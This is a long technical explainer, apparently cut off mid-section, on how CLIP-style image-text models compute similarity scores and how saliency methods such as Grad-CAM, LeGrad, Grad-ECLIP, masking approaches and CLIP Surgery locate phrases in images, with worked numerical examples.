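# Locating text concepts in images with CLIP-style models, and making saliency maps easier to interpret

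## How CLIP matches images with text, and what a saliency map shows

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a method for training two neural networks together. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a word or sentence into a vector of the same length. Training moves the two vectors closer together when the text belongs to the picture and further apart when it does not. OpenAI released the first CLIP models in 2021, and other laboratories have since trained many more in the same way. People use these CLIP-style models to search photo collections by phrase, to classify images without labelled examples and to enable language models to process images.

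A CLIP-style model compares a phrase with a whole image and returns a single score. For a photograph of a heron in a marsh and the phrase "long beak", the score doesn't show which part of the photograph produced it. The usual way to recover that information is a saliency map, a heatmap that gives each region of the image a value for its relevance to the model's output. Reading the map correctly requires knowing how the model computes the score.

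### Contrastive training and the CLIP score

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. They searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that common subjects would not dominate. Their first model learned slowly because it had to predict each image's caption word by word, and the same image can come with very different texts. They then switched to the easier task of matching whole texts with whole images.

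The matching works on batches. Take N images with their N texts. The image encoder produces a vector u for each image and the text encoder a vector v for each text; these vectors are the embeddings, and because they have the same length they occupy one shared space in which any image can be compared with any text. The comparison is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

s(I, t) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

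It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. This cosine similarity is the CLIP score. A batch yields an N by N table of scores, with the N true pairs on the diagonal. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, which makes over a billion possible pairings per batch, all but 32,768 of them wrong. Training lowers the following loss, where sᵢⱼ is the score of image i with text j:

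loss = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The fraction in the first logarithm is the probability that the model assigns to the right text for image i, out of all the texts in the batch. The fraction in the second is the probability that it assigns to the right image for text i, out of all the images. The temperature τ is a learned number that controls how strongly a small difference in cosine similarity affects these probabilities.

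SigLIP, a widely used successor to CLIP from Google DeepMind, is trained with a different loss. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) classifies each image-text pair separately as a match or non-match, so a pair's loss no longer depends on the other scores in the batch. The score is still a cosine between two embeddings.

Once trained, the two encoders can classify images without labelled examples of the categories, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes one sentence per class, typically "A photo of a {label}.", embeds each sentence, and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes. This matched ResNet-50, an older network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled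 images.

The wording of the prompt affects CLIP's results. Using the template sentence instead of the bare class name raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Bare names do worse partly because some are ambiguous. ImageNet has classes for both the bird and the machine called "crane", and the text encoder can't tell which is meant from the word alone. A heatmap for "crane" starts from the same text vector, so it has the same ambiguity.

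A CLIP score also means little on its own. Suppose "heron" scores 0.28 and "stork" 0.25 on some image. Radford and colleagues allowed scores to be scaled by a factor of at most 100. At that maximum, the difference of 0.03 becomes odds of e³, or about 20 to 1, in favor of "heron". A small difference between cosines can therefore make the classification strongly favor one label, and a map of what raised the "heron" score differs from a map of why "heron" beat "stork".

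### Inside the image encoder

Most CLIP-style models today use a vision transformer as the image encoder. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which treats square patches of an image the way a language model treats words. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, cut into squares of 16 × 16, gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, which a linear map turns into a vector called a patch token. The network adds a position embedding to each token, a learned vector specific to its position, because otherwise it would have no information about how the patches were arranged. It also adds a class token, which starts as the same learned vector for every image and doesn't correspond to any location in the image.

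The 197 tokens then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in the "Base" size and 24 in "Large". Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of parallel attention heads, 12 in Base and 16 in Large. For each token, a head gives all 197 tokens weights that sum to one, transforms the tokens linearly, and takes their weighted sum. Information moves between parts of the image only in this step, and it can move any distance, so even in the first layer a patch in the top corner can draw on one at the bottom. The second part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately.

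Neither part overwrites the tokens. Each adds its output to what is already there:

Ẑˡ = MSAˡ(Zˡ⁻¹) + Zˡ⁻¹, Zˡ = MLPˡ(Ẑˡ) + Ẑˡ

Here Zˡ stands for all tokens after layer l, and MSA for the attention heads together. The equations leave out layer normalization, a rescaling step. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the class token alone by a matrix, the final projection, which maps it into the space shared with text. The result is the image embedding. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) points out that, because each layer adds to the residual stream, the embedding is a sum of contributions from separate layers, heads and patches. Several methods for making saliency maps rely on this decomposition.

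A model's name gives its size and patch width, so ViT-B/16 is a Base model with 16-pixel patches. It cuts a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, while ViT-L/14 cuts the same image into 256. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) includes a version of B/16 that cuts a 512-pixel image into 1,024 patches. The grid limits how fine a saliency map can be. With 196 patches, a heron's beak may fill only one or two.

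SigLIP and SigLIP 2 use attention pooling instead of a class token. After the last layer, a learned query vector assigns a weight to each patch token, and the weighted sum passes through a small further network to become the image embedding. This matters when tracing a score back to a location in the image, because the final patch tokens feed directly into the embedding. In a class-token model, the final patch tokens are not used, and patches affect the embedding only through information that the layers' attention has already passed to the class token.

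### Why location plays no part in the training

The loss depends only on the table of scores. Each score compares one vector for the whole image with one vector for the whole text, without using any boxes or outlines. Two encoders that produce the same table have the same loss, even if one encodes "heron" in the patches that show the bird and the other spreads it across patches of sky. Radford and colleagues also trained on random square crops of their images without changing the captions, so a caption could count as a match for a crop that was missing part of what the caption described.

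CLIP's training does not force the model to work out which property belongs to which object. *No Hard Negatives Required* (Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) traces this to two causes. First, captions tend to be long, and a list of the words in a long caption is usually enough to pick out the right image from a batch. Second, pooling everything into one vector mixes nouns and adjectives from different parts of the image. As an example, the paper cites an earlier experiment in which CLIP matched a picture of a purple eggplant and a lemon with "a purple lemon".

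CLIP-style models do contain information about place. Position embeddings are added at the input, some captions mention layout, and the class token has to gather its evidence about the heron from some of the image patches. Gandelsman and colleagues found usable localization inside CLIP, although nobody had trained it to localize. But the loss doesn't guarantee that this information is in a convenient form, or that a given way of reading it out will identify the right patches.

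Some newer encoders are trained on location. Tschannen and colleagues count localization among the areas where plain CLIP-style models lag. In training SigLIP 2, they attach a temporary text decoder to the patch tokens and train it to predict the box around whatever a phrase describes, and the phrase for a given box, using boxes from an automatic detector. In the last fifth of training, they add losses meant to improve what the patch tokens encode about their surroundings. The released model omits the decoder, so its ordinary output is again one embedding for the whole image.

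Many encoders are available in 2026. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TIPSv2*, list OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP), MetaCLIP, EVA, SigLIP and Perception Encoder among the current contrastive models. They treat SigLIP 2 and their own TIPSv2 as attempts to both match whole images with text and produce good patch tokens. DINOv3 learns from images alone and gets a text encoder afterwards. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, compared 70 vision encoders, not all of them CLIP-style, by connecting each to three language models.

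### What a heatmap can answer

An attribution method divides a model's output among the parts of its input. Applied to a CLIP score, it gives each pixel or patch a share of the score, and the saliency map displays those shares. Other saliency maps come from comparing each patch directly with the text, and they look the same to the reader. A heatmap for "heron" may therefore answer any of three questions.

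A person can outline the heron in the photograph without knowing anything about the model. A saliency map's localization is how well it overlaps that outline.

A saliency map for "heron" is faithful if it marks the regions that raised the model's score for that word. If the herons in the training photographs mostly stood among reeds, then reeds may raise the score, and a map that marks them is faithful even though it doesn't locate the bird. Comparing a map with outlines drawn by people therefore cannot establish faithfulness. *LeGrad* (Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues, 2024) tests for it by covering parts of the image in order of their supposed relevance and recording how quickly the model's accuracy falls. A hot region also doesn't prove that the concept is in the image, since CLIP can give a high score to something absent, an error called concept hallucination.

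A saliency map does not show what it was about the marked regions that raised the score. Even an entirely faithful map that marks the heron's neck does not show whether the curve of the neck, its colour or the texture of the feathers mattered. Gandelsman and colleagues criticise heatmaps in general for not showing how attributes such as size or shape affect the output. Explaining which attributes mattered requires words or examples.

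Concept bottleneck models are designed to give reasons for their predictions in words. Such a model first scores a list of named concepts ("long neck", "grey wings", "webbed feet") and then predicts the class from those scores alone. When the scores come from CLIP, however, each one applies to the whole image, so a grey sky may raise the score for "grey wings". A saliency map for each concept would let a reader check which part of the image raised the score, provided that the map is faithful.

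### How researchers score a map against an outline

The question about place is the easiest of the three to test. Bousselham and colleagues follow a common protocol. They take 4,276 ImageNet images in which people have marked the object, make a heatmap for "A photo of a [class]", rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and keep everything above 0.5. This produces a mask, which divides the image into object and background. Rescaling sets the highest value in every map to 1, however weak the original response was.

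Suppose the image has 196 patches, the mask covers 60 of them, the heron truly covers 50, and 40 are common to both.

| | Heron | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the mask | 40 | 20 |
| Outside the mask | 10 | 126 |

Pixel accuracy is the share of the image that the mask classifies correctly, which is (40 + 126)/196 = 166/196, or 85%, in this example. Researchers normally count pixels, but this example counts patches to keep the arithmetic short. Intersection over union (IoU), a stricter measure, divides the area where the prediction and the ground truth overlap by the total area they cover. The IoU is 40/70 = 0.57 for the heron and 126/156 = 0.81 for the background. The average of the two, called mean IoU (mIoU), is 0.69.

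A poor mask can have high accuracy because most of an image is usually background. An empty mask, which finds no heron, would be 146/196 = 74% accurate, but its mIoU would be 0.37. Both measures also depend on the 0.5 threshold, whereas mean average precision doesn't. It ranks the pixels from highest to lowest saliency and, at each true object pixel, calculates the share of pixels ranked so far that belong to the object. It averages these shares, then takes the mean over images or classes.

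On tests with many categories, mIoU is the average over all of them, and it can be very low for models that match whole images well. Cao and colleagues measured this on TIPS, the predecessor of TIPSv2, using a benchmark in which the model labels image regions given only the names of 150 categories. The largest TIPS model scored 2.6%, while a smaller one trained to imitate it scored 20.8%, although the larger model did better on all the other tasks. In further experiments with a teacher and student of equal size, the student scored 5.9% when three quarters of its patches were masked during training, and 20.0% when no patches were masked and it had to match the teacher on all of them. The gain disappeared when the student started from the teacher's weights instead of random ones, so supervising the visible patches was not sufficient alone.

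## Attribution by gradients, attention and masking

Some attribution methods calculate how a small change inside the encoder would affect a CLIP score. Others use the encoder's attention weights, or remove part of the image and record the new score.

Researchers built most of these methods for classifiers, which have one output per class. With a CLIP-style model, the cosine similarity s replaces the class output. The text vector t stays fixed while the method works through the image encoder, so each new phrase normally requires a new calculation.

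### Grad-CAM on a CLIP score

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, presented a method for convolutional networks, an older kind of image network that slides small filters across the picture. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that records how strongly the filter responded at each position. Grad-CAM adds the feature maps together, weighting each by its effect on the output:

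αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = ReLU( Σₖ αₖ Aᵏ )

The derivative ∂s/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ is how fast the score rises as filter k's response at row i and column j increases. Its average over all Z positions is the filter's weight αₖ. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. If a filter responds to long curved shapes, and stronger responses raise the score for "heron", its weight is positive and it adds heat wherever those shapes appear.

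Selvaraju and colleagues used the last convolutional layer because its filters respond to meaningful features, such as object parts, and its grid still preserves their positions. They added the ReLU because maps without it sometimes highlighted more than the target class. Each map takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass, the calculation that produces the derivatives. The maps resembled those made by covering the image one piece at a time, which needs a new forward pass for every piece and takes orders of magnitude more computation.

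The formula works for any differentiable output, including a CLIP score. Grad-CAM applies directly to CLIP models that have a convolutional image encoder. A vision transformer has no feature maps, so Bousselham and colleagues treat each dimension of the patch tokens as a filter and the patches as its grid.

This substitution fails at the last layer of a class-token model. The score depends only on the final class token, so the derivative with respect to every final patch token is zero and the map is blank. In *Grad-ECLIP*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore applied Grad-CAM to the next-to-last layer. Bousselham and colleagues got their best results from layer 8 of the 12 in ViT-B/16.

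The averaging step also suits transformers poorly. In convolutional networks that end by averaging each feature map over all positions, a filter's response has the same effect on the score wherever it occurs, so averaging the derivatives loses nothing. In a transformer, a patch's effect depends on which tokens attend to it and through which heads. The derivative for one token dimension might be +0.4 at the heron's neck and −0.4 in the reeds. These average to zero, so the dimension drops out of the map even though it affected the score in both places. Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps for CLIP highlighted points unrelated to the phrase, and concluded that a transformer's layer features don't suit this family of methods.

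### Raw attention and rollout

A transformer's attention weights can serve directly as a saliency map. Raw attention averages, over the heads of the last layer, the weight that the class token gives each patch. For attention-pooling models such as SigLIP, it uses the pooling layer's weights instead.

However, attention in the last layer shows only the final step, and by then a patch token contains information from other patches, gathered in earlier layers. Attention rollout traces these indirect routes by multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers. If the class token's attention weight on token A is 0.6 in one layer, and token A's weight on patch 7 is 0.5 in the layer before, that route adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to patch 7's total. The matrix product sums the contributions of all such routes.

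Both methods produce the same map for every phrase, whether "heron", "reeds" or "bicycle", because the image encoder computes its attention weights from the image alone. The text vector enters only at the end, when the model compares it with the image embedding. The map may show which patches the encoder used, but it can't explain why one phrase scored higher than another.

Attention weights also leave out the contents of the value vectors, the transformed patch tokens that a head adds together using those weights. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) object to attention-only methods for this reason in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*. A patch of sky may have a large weight even though its value vector has no effect on the score for "heron", or lowers it.

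### Weighting attention by its gradient

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from the output score through the whole calculation, dividing each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If a unit has a relevance of 0.20 and three quarters of its input came from one unit below, that unit receives 0.15. Repeating this down to the input gives every patch a share of the score. LRP is hard to apply in practice because each type of layer needs its own rule for the division. Chefer, Gur and Wolf extended LRP to transformers in 2020, but Bousselham and colleagues describe the result as computationally heavy and hard to transfer, because every module of a new architecture needs its own implementation.

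In 2021 the same three researchers published a simpler method, which appears in later papers as "CheferCAM" or "GAME". It multiplies each attention weight by the derivative of the score with respect to that weight. Within one head, let Aᵢⱼ be the weight that token i gives to token j, and vⱼ the value vector of token j. The head's output for token i is oᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, so

∂s/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · vⱼ

where gᵢ is the gradient of the score with respect to oᵢ, the direction in which a change to oᵢ raises the score fastest. The derivative is large when patch j's value vector points in that direction, however little attention the patch receives. Multiplying it by Aᵢⱼ gives approximately what patch j now contributes to the score by this route. The gradient depends on the text vector, so the map changes with the phrase.

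Chefer, Gur and Wolf set negative products to zero and average the rest over the heads, which leaves one matrix Ā per layer. They combine the layers by matrix multiplication, as rollout does. A relevance matrix R starts as the identity, and each layer updates it by R ← R + ĀR. The class token's row in the final R is the map.

An invented example with two patches and one head shows how much depends on the choice of quantity.

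| | Heron's neck | Empty sky |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight A | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| Derivative ∂s/∂A | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Product of the two | 0.010 | 0.015 |

Raw attention marks the sky 15 times as strongly as the neck. The product narrows the gap, but the sky still scores higher. Bousselham and colleagues observed this on real images, where raw attention tended to concentrate on a few background patches and the maps from Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method had similar spots.

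### LeGrad

LeGrad, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, uses the derivative alone, which in the example favors the neck by ten to one. It begins by calculating a score at each layer l. It averages all the tokens at that layer into one vector z̄ˡ and takes the dot product with the text vector:

sˡ = z̄ˡ · t

The next step is the derivative of sˡ with respect to every entry of that layer's attention map. In ViT-B/16 this means 12 heads with 197 × 197 weights each, or 465,708 derivatives per layer. LeGrad sets the negative ones to zero, then averages over the h heads and over all n + 1 tokens that could be paying attention:

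Eˡⱼ = 1/(h(n+1)) Σ_heads Σᵢ ( ∂sˡ/∂Aˡᵢⱼ )⁺

This leaves one number for each token j, which measures how much the layer's score would rise if other tokens attended more to j. LeGrad discards the class token's number, averages the rest over the layers, arranges them in the patch grid, and rescales the result to between 0 and 1.

Bousselham and colleagues checked these choices with their covering test, covering the regions that the map rated lowest first and averaging the accuracy up to 90% coverage. Accuracy stays high for longer with a better map, so a higher score is better. The full method scored 54.5 with a ViT-L/14 model. Keeping the negative derivatives alone reduced the score to 52.0, and computing every layer's derivatives from the final features instead of the layer's own tokens alone reduced it to 49.3. Both changes together reduced it to 47.8.

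The most informative layer also varied between models. In ViT-L/14 it was the last layer with OpenAI's weights and the next-to-last with MetaCLIP's. For the class "person", the middle layers responded more than usual. Averaging over layers avoids having to pick one in advance. It works better for LeGrad than for Grad-CAM, where Bousselham and colleagues gained little from it. They attributed this to activations having different ranges in different layers.

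To handle attention pooling, LeGrad applies SigLIP's pooling layer to the tokens of every layer, not only the last. It takes the dot product of each pooled vector with the text vector and differentiates it with respect to the pooling weights instead of the self-attention map. Every method that Bousselham and colleagues tried on SigLIP also highlighted certain background regions regardless of the prompt. To remove these regions, they made a map for the empty prompt "a photo of" and set the heron map to zero wherever the empty-prompt map exceeded 0.8.

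CLIP compares the text only with the final image embedding. It never computes the scores sˡ, so a large part of LeGrad's map explains substitutes for the CLIP score. LeGrad's derivative also measures potential influence, not actual contribution. In the example above, the sky contributed more than the neck through that head (0.015 against 0.010) because it received much more attention. For that head, LeGrad's map would look more sensible to a person but be less accurate about where the score came from.

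### Grad-ECLIP and the information bottleneck

Zhao and colleagues designed Grad-ECLIP specifically for CLIP. It works on the last layer and considers only what the class token receives there:

Hⱼ = ReLU( λⱼ (w · vⱼ) )

Here w is the gradient of the score with respect to the attention output for the class token, and vⱼ is again patch j's value vector. If λⱼ were the attention weight, this would be the product that Chefer, Gur and Wolf use, for a single layer and token. Zhao and colleagues found that CLIP's attention weights were so concentrated on a few patches that the resulting map looked like raw attention. The softmax causes this concentration because it uses an exponential to turn similarities between tokens into weights. Similarities of 2, 6 and 10 become weights of about 0.0003, 0.018 and 0.98. Grad-ECLIP instead sets λ by rescaling the similarities to the range 0 to 1, which gives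 0, 0.5 and 1 in this example. Applying the same procedure to the text encoder shows which words in a caption mattered most.

Grad-ECLIP also runs the attention layer with a single head instead of the usual twelve. With all twelve, the maps included some of the object's surroundings. The single-head maps are cleaner, but CLIP computes its real score with twelve heads and may have used the surroundings as evidence.

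Zhao and colleagues found that image maps were most faithful when they used only the last layer. They measured how well the model matched images with captions as they added pixels in the map's order and as they removed them, then subtracted the average for removal from the average for addition. For image retrieval, the difference was 0.033 with one layer, 0.027 with two and −0.044 with four. This result is compatible with LeGrad's, because Zhao and colleagues used ViT-B/16, which also did best with few layers in Bousselham and colleagues' covering test. Only the larger models in that test benefited from more layers.

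The multimodal information bottleneck (M2IB) of Wang, Rudner and Wilson finds the important regions by optimization. It adds noise to the tokens at one layer of the encoder and adjusts the amount at each place for the particular image and phrase:

Z = λ ⊙ f + σ(1 − λ) ⊙ ε

In this formula, f stands for the original features, ε for random noise, σ for the strength of the noise, and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication. Where λ is 1, the features pass through unchanged, and where it is 0, only noise remains. The optimization favors high cosine similarity with the text and penalizes the information about the image that passes through, so λ stays high where the match depends on the features. β sets the weight of this penalty, and a smaller β enlarges the highlighted area. Wang and colleagues warn that the map is sensitive to β, to σ and to the choice of layer. Some of their maps covered only a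 fraction of the relevant object, possibly because the model relied on only a few patterns in it.

### Masking the image

Masking methods need no access to the inside of the model. They change the image, run the encoder again and compare the scores.

RISE masks the image many times at random and records the CLIP score for each masked version. A region's value is the average score over the masks that left it visible. Wang and colleagues used 2,048 image masks when they tested RISE on CLIP, and each mask required its own forward pass.

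LIME divides the image into regions, typically patches of similar colour called superpixels, and hides random combinations of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which regions were visible. Each region's coefficient is its importance. The linear model only has to be accurate for variations of this one image.

SHAP uses an idea from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides the winnings of a team among its members. Suppose the image starts fully hidden and the regions appear one at a time. Each region changes the score when it appears, by an amount that depends on what is already visible. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

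φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × ( s(S ∪ {i}) − s(S) )

The sum runs over all sets S of regions that don't include region i, n is the number of regions, and s(S) is the score with only S visible. The values add up to the score of the whole image minus the score of the fully hidden image. With 196 patches there are about 10⁵⁹ possible sets, so in practice SHAP samples a few thousand. Its usual version, KernelSHAP, estimates the values with a weighted linear fit much like LIME's.

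All three methods have to replace the hidden region with something, and a vision transformer processes the replacement as part of the picture. The encoder turns a grey square into a token like any other patch, and other tokens attend to it. Photographs with flat grey squares were presumably rare in training, so part of the change in score may come from the strange picture and not from the missing heron. Black, blurred or noisy patches can each give a different result. Wang and colleagues also mention that the outline of the hidden area can reveal what was there. For example, a grey shape with a long neck and thin legs still looks like a heron.

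### Blocking attention instead of pixels

*Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) introduced Concept Cluster Importance (CCI), which hides patches inside the encoder instead of changing the image's pixels. It first groups similar patch tokens using k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. The paper's illustrations show seven groups. One might correspond to the bird, another to the water and another to the reeds.

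CCI then runs the encoder once per group. In every layer and every head, it sets the similarity values for the group's patches to −∞ before the softmax. Since the exponential of −∞ is zero, these patches receive no attention. Comparing the new class token with the text gives a score sₖ, and the group's importance is its share of the total drop:

Δsₖ = s − sₖ

wₖ = Δsₖ / Σⱼ Δsⱼ

Every patch in group k gets the value wₖ on the map.

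The aim is to stop the class token from gathering information from the group. To do this, the formula has to block all the other tokens as well. If only the class token lost access to the heron's patches, a neighbouring patch of reeds could still pick up information about the heron in layer 3 and pass it to the class token in layer 4.

Blocking attention disturbs the input less than painting pixels grey. The encoder has fewer tokens to draw on, but the other patches keep their original pixels and positions, and there are no artificial edges or tokens representing a grey square. Agarwal and colleagues describe this as preserving the input distribution, which is true of the pixels but not of all the later computation. Attention weights must still sum to one, so blocking some tokens raises the weights on the rest. If the class token gave 0.5 of its weight to the heron, 0.3 to the reeds and 0.2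 to the sky, blocking the heron raises the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The change in score therefore reflects both the loss of the heron and the greater influence of the background. CLIP was also never trained with blocked attention.

Errors in the grouping carry over to the map. If k-means puts a grey neck and grey reeds in one group, they receive the same value. The normalization can also produce large or negative weights, because removing a group sometimes raises the score. Drops of 0.05, −0.03 and −0.01 sum to only 0.01, and dividing by that sum gives weights of 5, −3 and −1.

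Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to look for the causes of CLIP's mistakes. They made a map for each wrong prediction and used outlines from a separate segmentation model to check whether the map overlapped more with the foreground or the background. They attributed 9.1% of the errors on ImageNet to the background. Another 46.6% were confusions between similar-looking things, such as a chimpanzee and a siamang, with the map on the animal. CLIP could also rely on the background when it was correct, as when it recognized a water ouzel from the water around it.

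### When gradients and masking disagree

Gradients measure the effect of a small change and masking measures the effect of a complete removal. The two can give opposite answers when the image contains the same evidence twice. Take a photograph with two herons among reeds, and suppose that the score for "heron" depends on whichever bird is clearer, plus a little on the reeds:

s = 0.20 + 0.10 × max(a, b) + 0.03 × c

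Here a, b and c are the clarity of the left heron, the right heron and the reeds, respectively. With a = 1, b = 0.9 and c = 1, the score is 0.33. The first row of the table gives each region's derivative times its clarity, the second gives the drop in score from masking that region alone, and the third gives its Shapley value.

| | Left heron | Right heron | Reeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × clarity | 0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |
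| Drop when masked alone | 0.01 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Shapley value | 0.055 | 0.045 | 0.03 |

The gradient map highlights the left heron most, while the masking map highlights the reeds. Masking the left heron barely changes the score because the right heron is still visible. Both results are correct, since the score does respond to small changes in the left heron even though it hardly responds to its removal. But a reader who saw only the masking map would conclude that CLIP recognized the herons mainly by the reeds, and the gradient map alone would suggest that the right heron was irrelevant.

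Shapley values credit both herons because they average over orderings, including those in which each heron is added before the other. RISE also credits both, since some of its random masks hide the two birds at once. In CCI, k-means will probably put the herons in one group because they look alike, and removing that group lowers the score by the full 0.10. Grouping helps less when the duplicate evidence looks different. A beak and a pair of legs may each be enough to identify a heron but fall into separate groups, and removing only one of them would again change the score little.

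### Speed

Bousselham and colleagues timed several methods over 1,000 images on ViT-B/16. Zhao and colleagues ran a separate comparison on an RTX 3090 graphics card, and the table shows their results in images per second, converted from seconds per image. Comparisons are safest within a column because the two set-ups differ.

| Method | Bousselham and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
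| Grad-CAM | 108 | 88 |
| LeGrad | 96 | – |
| Raw attention | – | 85 |
| Grad-ECLIP | – | 61 |
| Rollout | – | 34 |
| Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) | 21 | 44 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 4.0 | – |
| Token decomposition map | 3.8 | – |
| M2IB | – | 1.7 |
| RISE | – | 0.16 |

LeGrad uses several layers but is almost as fast as Grad-CAM, because it adds the layers' maps together. Chefer, Gur and Wolf's method is slower because it multiplies large matrices. The token decomposition map, which splits the image embedding into contributions from individual patches, is even slower, although it uses no gradients. RISE takes about six seconds per image because it needs thousands of forward passes. CCI with seven groups needs only eight passes through the image encoder, one for the original score and one for each group.

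## Why patch-by-text similarity highlights the wrong regions

Most of the methods so far that respond to the phrase need gradients or extra passes through the encoder. A simpler one needs neither. The encoder ends with a token for every patch as well as the class token, and the final projection works on any of them. Projecting the patch tokens and comparing each with the text vector gives one cosine per patch:

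Mⱼ = (pⱼ · t) / (‖pⱼ‖ ‖t‖)

Here pⱼ is the projected token of patch j and t is the text embedding. A patch-text similarity map consists of these cosines arranged in the patch grid, enlarged to the size of the image and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. One forward pass is enough for any number of phrases.

A class-token model's score doesn't use the final patch tokens, so training never pushed the token of a heron patch towards the word "heron".

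### Reversed maps and spots of noise

*A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tests these maps with five of OpenAI's CLIP encoders on four datasets of images with outlined objects. It measures score contrast, the map's average value inside the outline minus its average outside, in percentage points. A map unrelated to the object would score about 0. All 20 combinations of encoder and dataset scored between −9.9 and −27.9, so map values were on average higher on the background than on the object. For example, a map for "heron" would tend to highlight the water and the sky.

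Bright spots also appeared in regions unrelated to the phrase. Both faults occurred with convolutional encoders and vision transformers, and Grad-CAM maps of ViT-B/16 were reversed too.

### The first suspect: pooling

Largely the same group had reported the reversal a year earlier in *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022). They attributed it to the pooling step, in which the encoder condenses its tokens into one vector. They first replaced CLIP's image encoder with DINO, a network trained on images alone whose attention follows objects well, but the similarity maps still marked the background.

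They then froze CLIP and trained a new pair of projections, one for images and one for text, on three million captioned images. They repeated this with three kinds of pooling:

| Pooling | mIoU | Score contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 17.9 | −13.9 |
| Average | 19.1 | −4.1 |
| Maximum | 35.5 | 16.7 |

Max pooling takes the highest value of each vector dimension over all patches, so each pooled value comes from one identifiable patch. With averaging, the patch whose value is closest to the pooled value may be a quite different one. Li and colleagues found that for about 115 of the 512 dimensions in ViT-B/16's embedding, the matching patch was on the object under max pooling but in the background under CLIP's own pooling. For 79 dimensions, it was the other way around. They called this change "semantic shift" and attributed the reversal to it.

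Their 2022 paper proposed two fixes. ECLIP (Explainable CLIP) trains new projections with max pooling, after multiplying the patch tokens by DINO's attention map to emphasize objects. It keeps the original weights for classification. RCLIP (Reversed CLIP) needs no training; it subtracts the similarity map from 1. On the VOC 2012 dataset with ViT-B/16, reversing the map raised mIoU from 17.5 to 36.3, and ECLIP reached 45.2.

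The pooling experiment showed that new projections give better maps when trained with maximum pooling, but not that better maps require different pooling. In 2023, the group obtained a positive score contrast with CLIP's original projections and no training, by changing the attention in the encoder's last layers. They now attributed the reversal to attention and listed ECLIP among the methods that fail to explain the original CLIP because they need extra training. Their DINO experiment doesn't fit easily with this new explanation, since DINO's attention follows objects and its map was still reversed.

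### Attention between unrelated patches

An attention head computes three vectors from each token: a query, a key and a value. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on the dot product of i's query with j's key. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and a scaling factor s, the head's output is

softmax(s Q Kᵀ) V

The queries and keys come from different learned matrices, so a patch need not give its highest weight to itself or to similar patches. A heron patch, for example, may take most of its information from the reeds. According to Li and colleagues, CLIP's heads do link regions of different content in this way, because its training doesn't supervise local relations.

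To measure the problem, they took the patch most similar to each label and calculated the share of its last-layer attention that fell inside the object's outline. The share was low in most cases with CLIP's own attention and high in most cases with their replacement, described below. But a low share can partly be a result of the reversed map, rather than evidence that attention links different content. When the map is reversed, the highest-scoring patch is often in the background, and if it attends to other background patches, the share is low even though the patches have similar content.

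A controlled experiment in *CorrCLIP* (Zhang, Liu and Tang, 2024) gives better evidence that attention is a cause of poor localization, because it changed only which patches could exchange information. Zhang, Liu and Tang restricted each patch's attention to patches of the same class and used the resulting tokens to label every region of an image. Accuracy rose substantially, then fell again when they gradually restored attention to patches of other classes, even if they restored only the most similar ones. Restricting attention to the same object worked about as well as restricting it to the same class. However, the experiment measured labelling accuracy and not the reversal itself.

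### Noise that doesn't depend on the text

Li and colleagues made a map for an empty string, and its bright spots were much the same as those in the maps for real labels. They confirmed the resemblance by summing the absolute differences between the maps on the Pascal Context dataset.

One proposed explanation is that CLIP has to distinguish a huge number of categories, and any one category activates only a few features. The rest are common to all texts and add a similar pattern to every map. LeGrad uses the empty prompt "a photo of" to correct the same kind of error.

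### CLIP Surgery

CLIP Surgery, the method that Li and colleagues built on these two diagnoses, leaves all of CLIP's weights unchanged. It has three parts.

The first is a different attention formula, which computes the weights from the values alone:

softmax(s V Vᵀ) V

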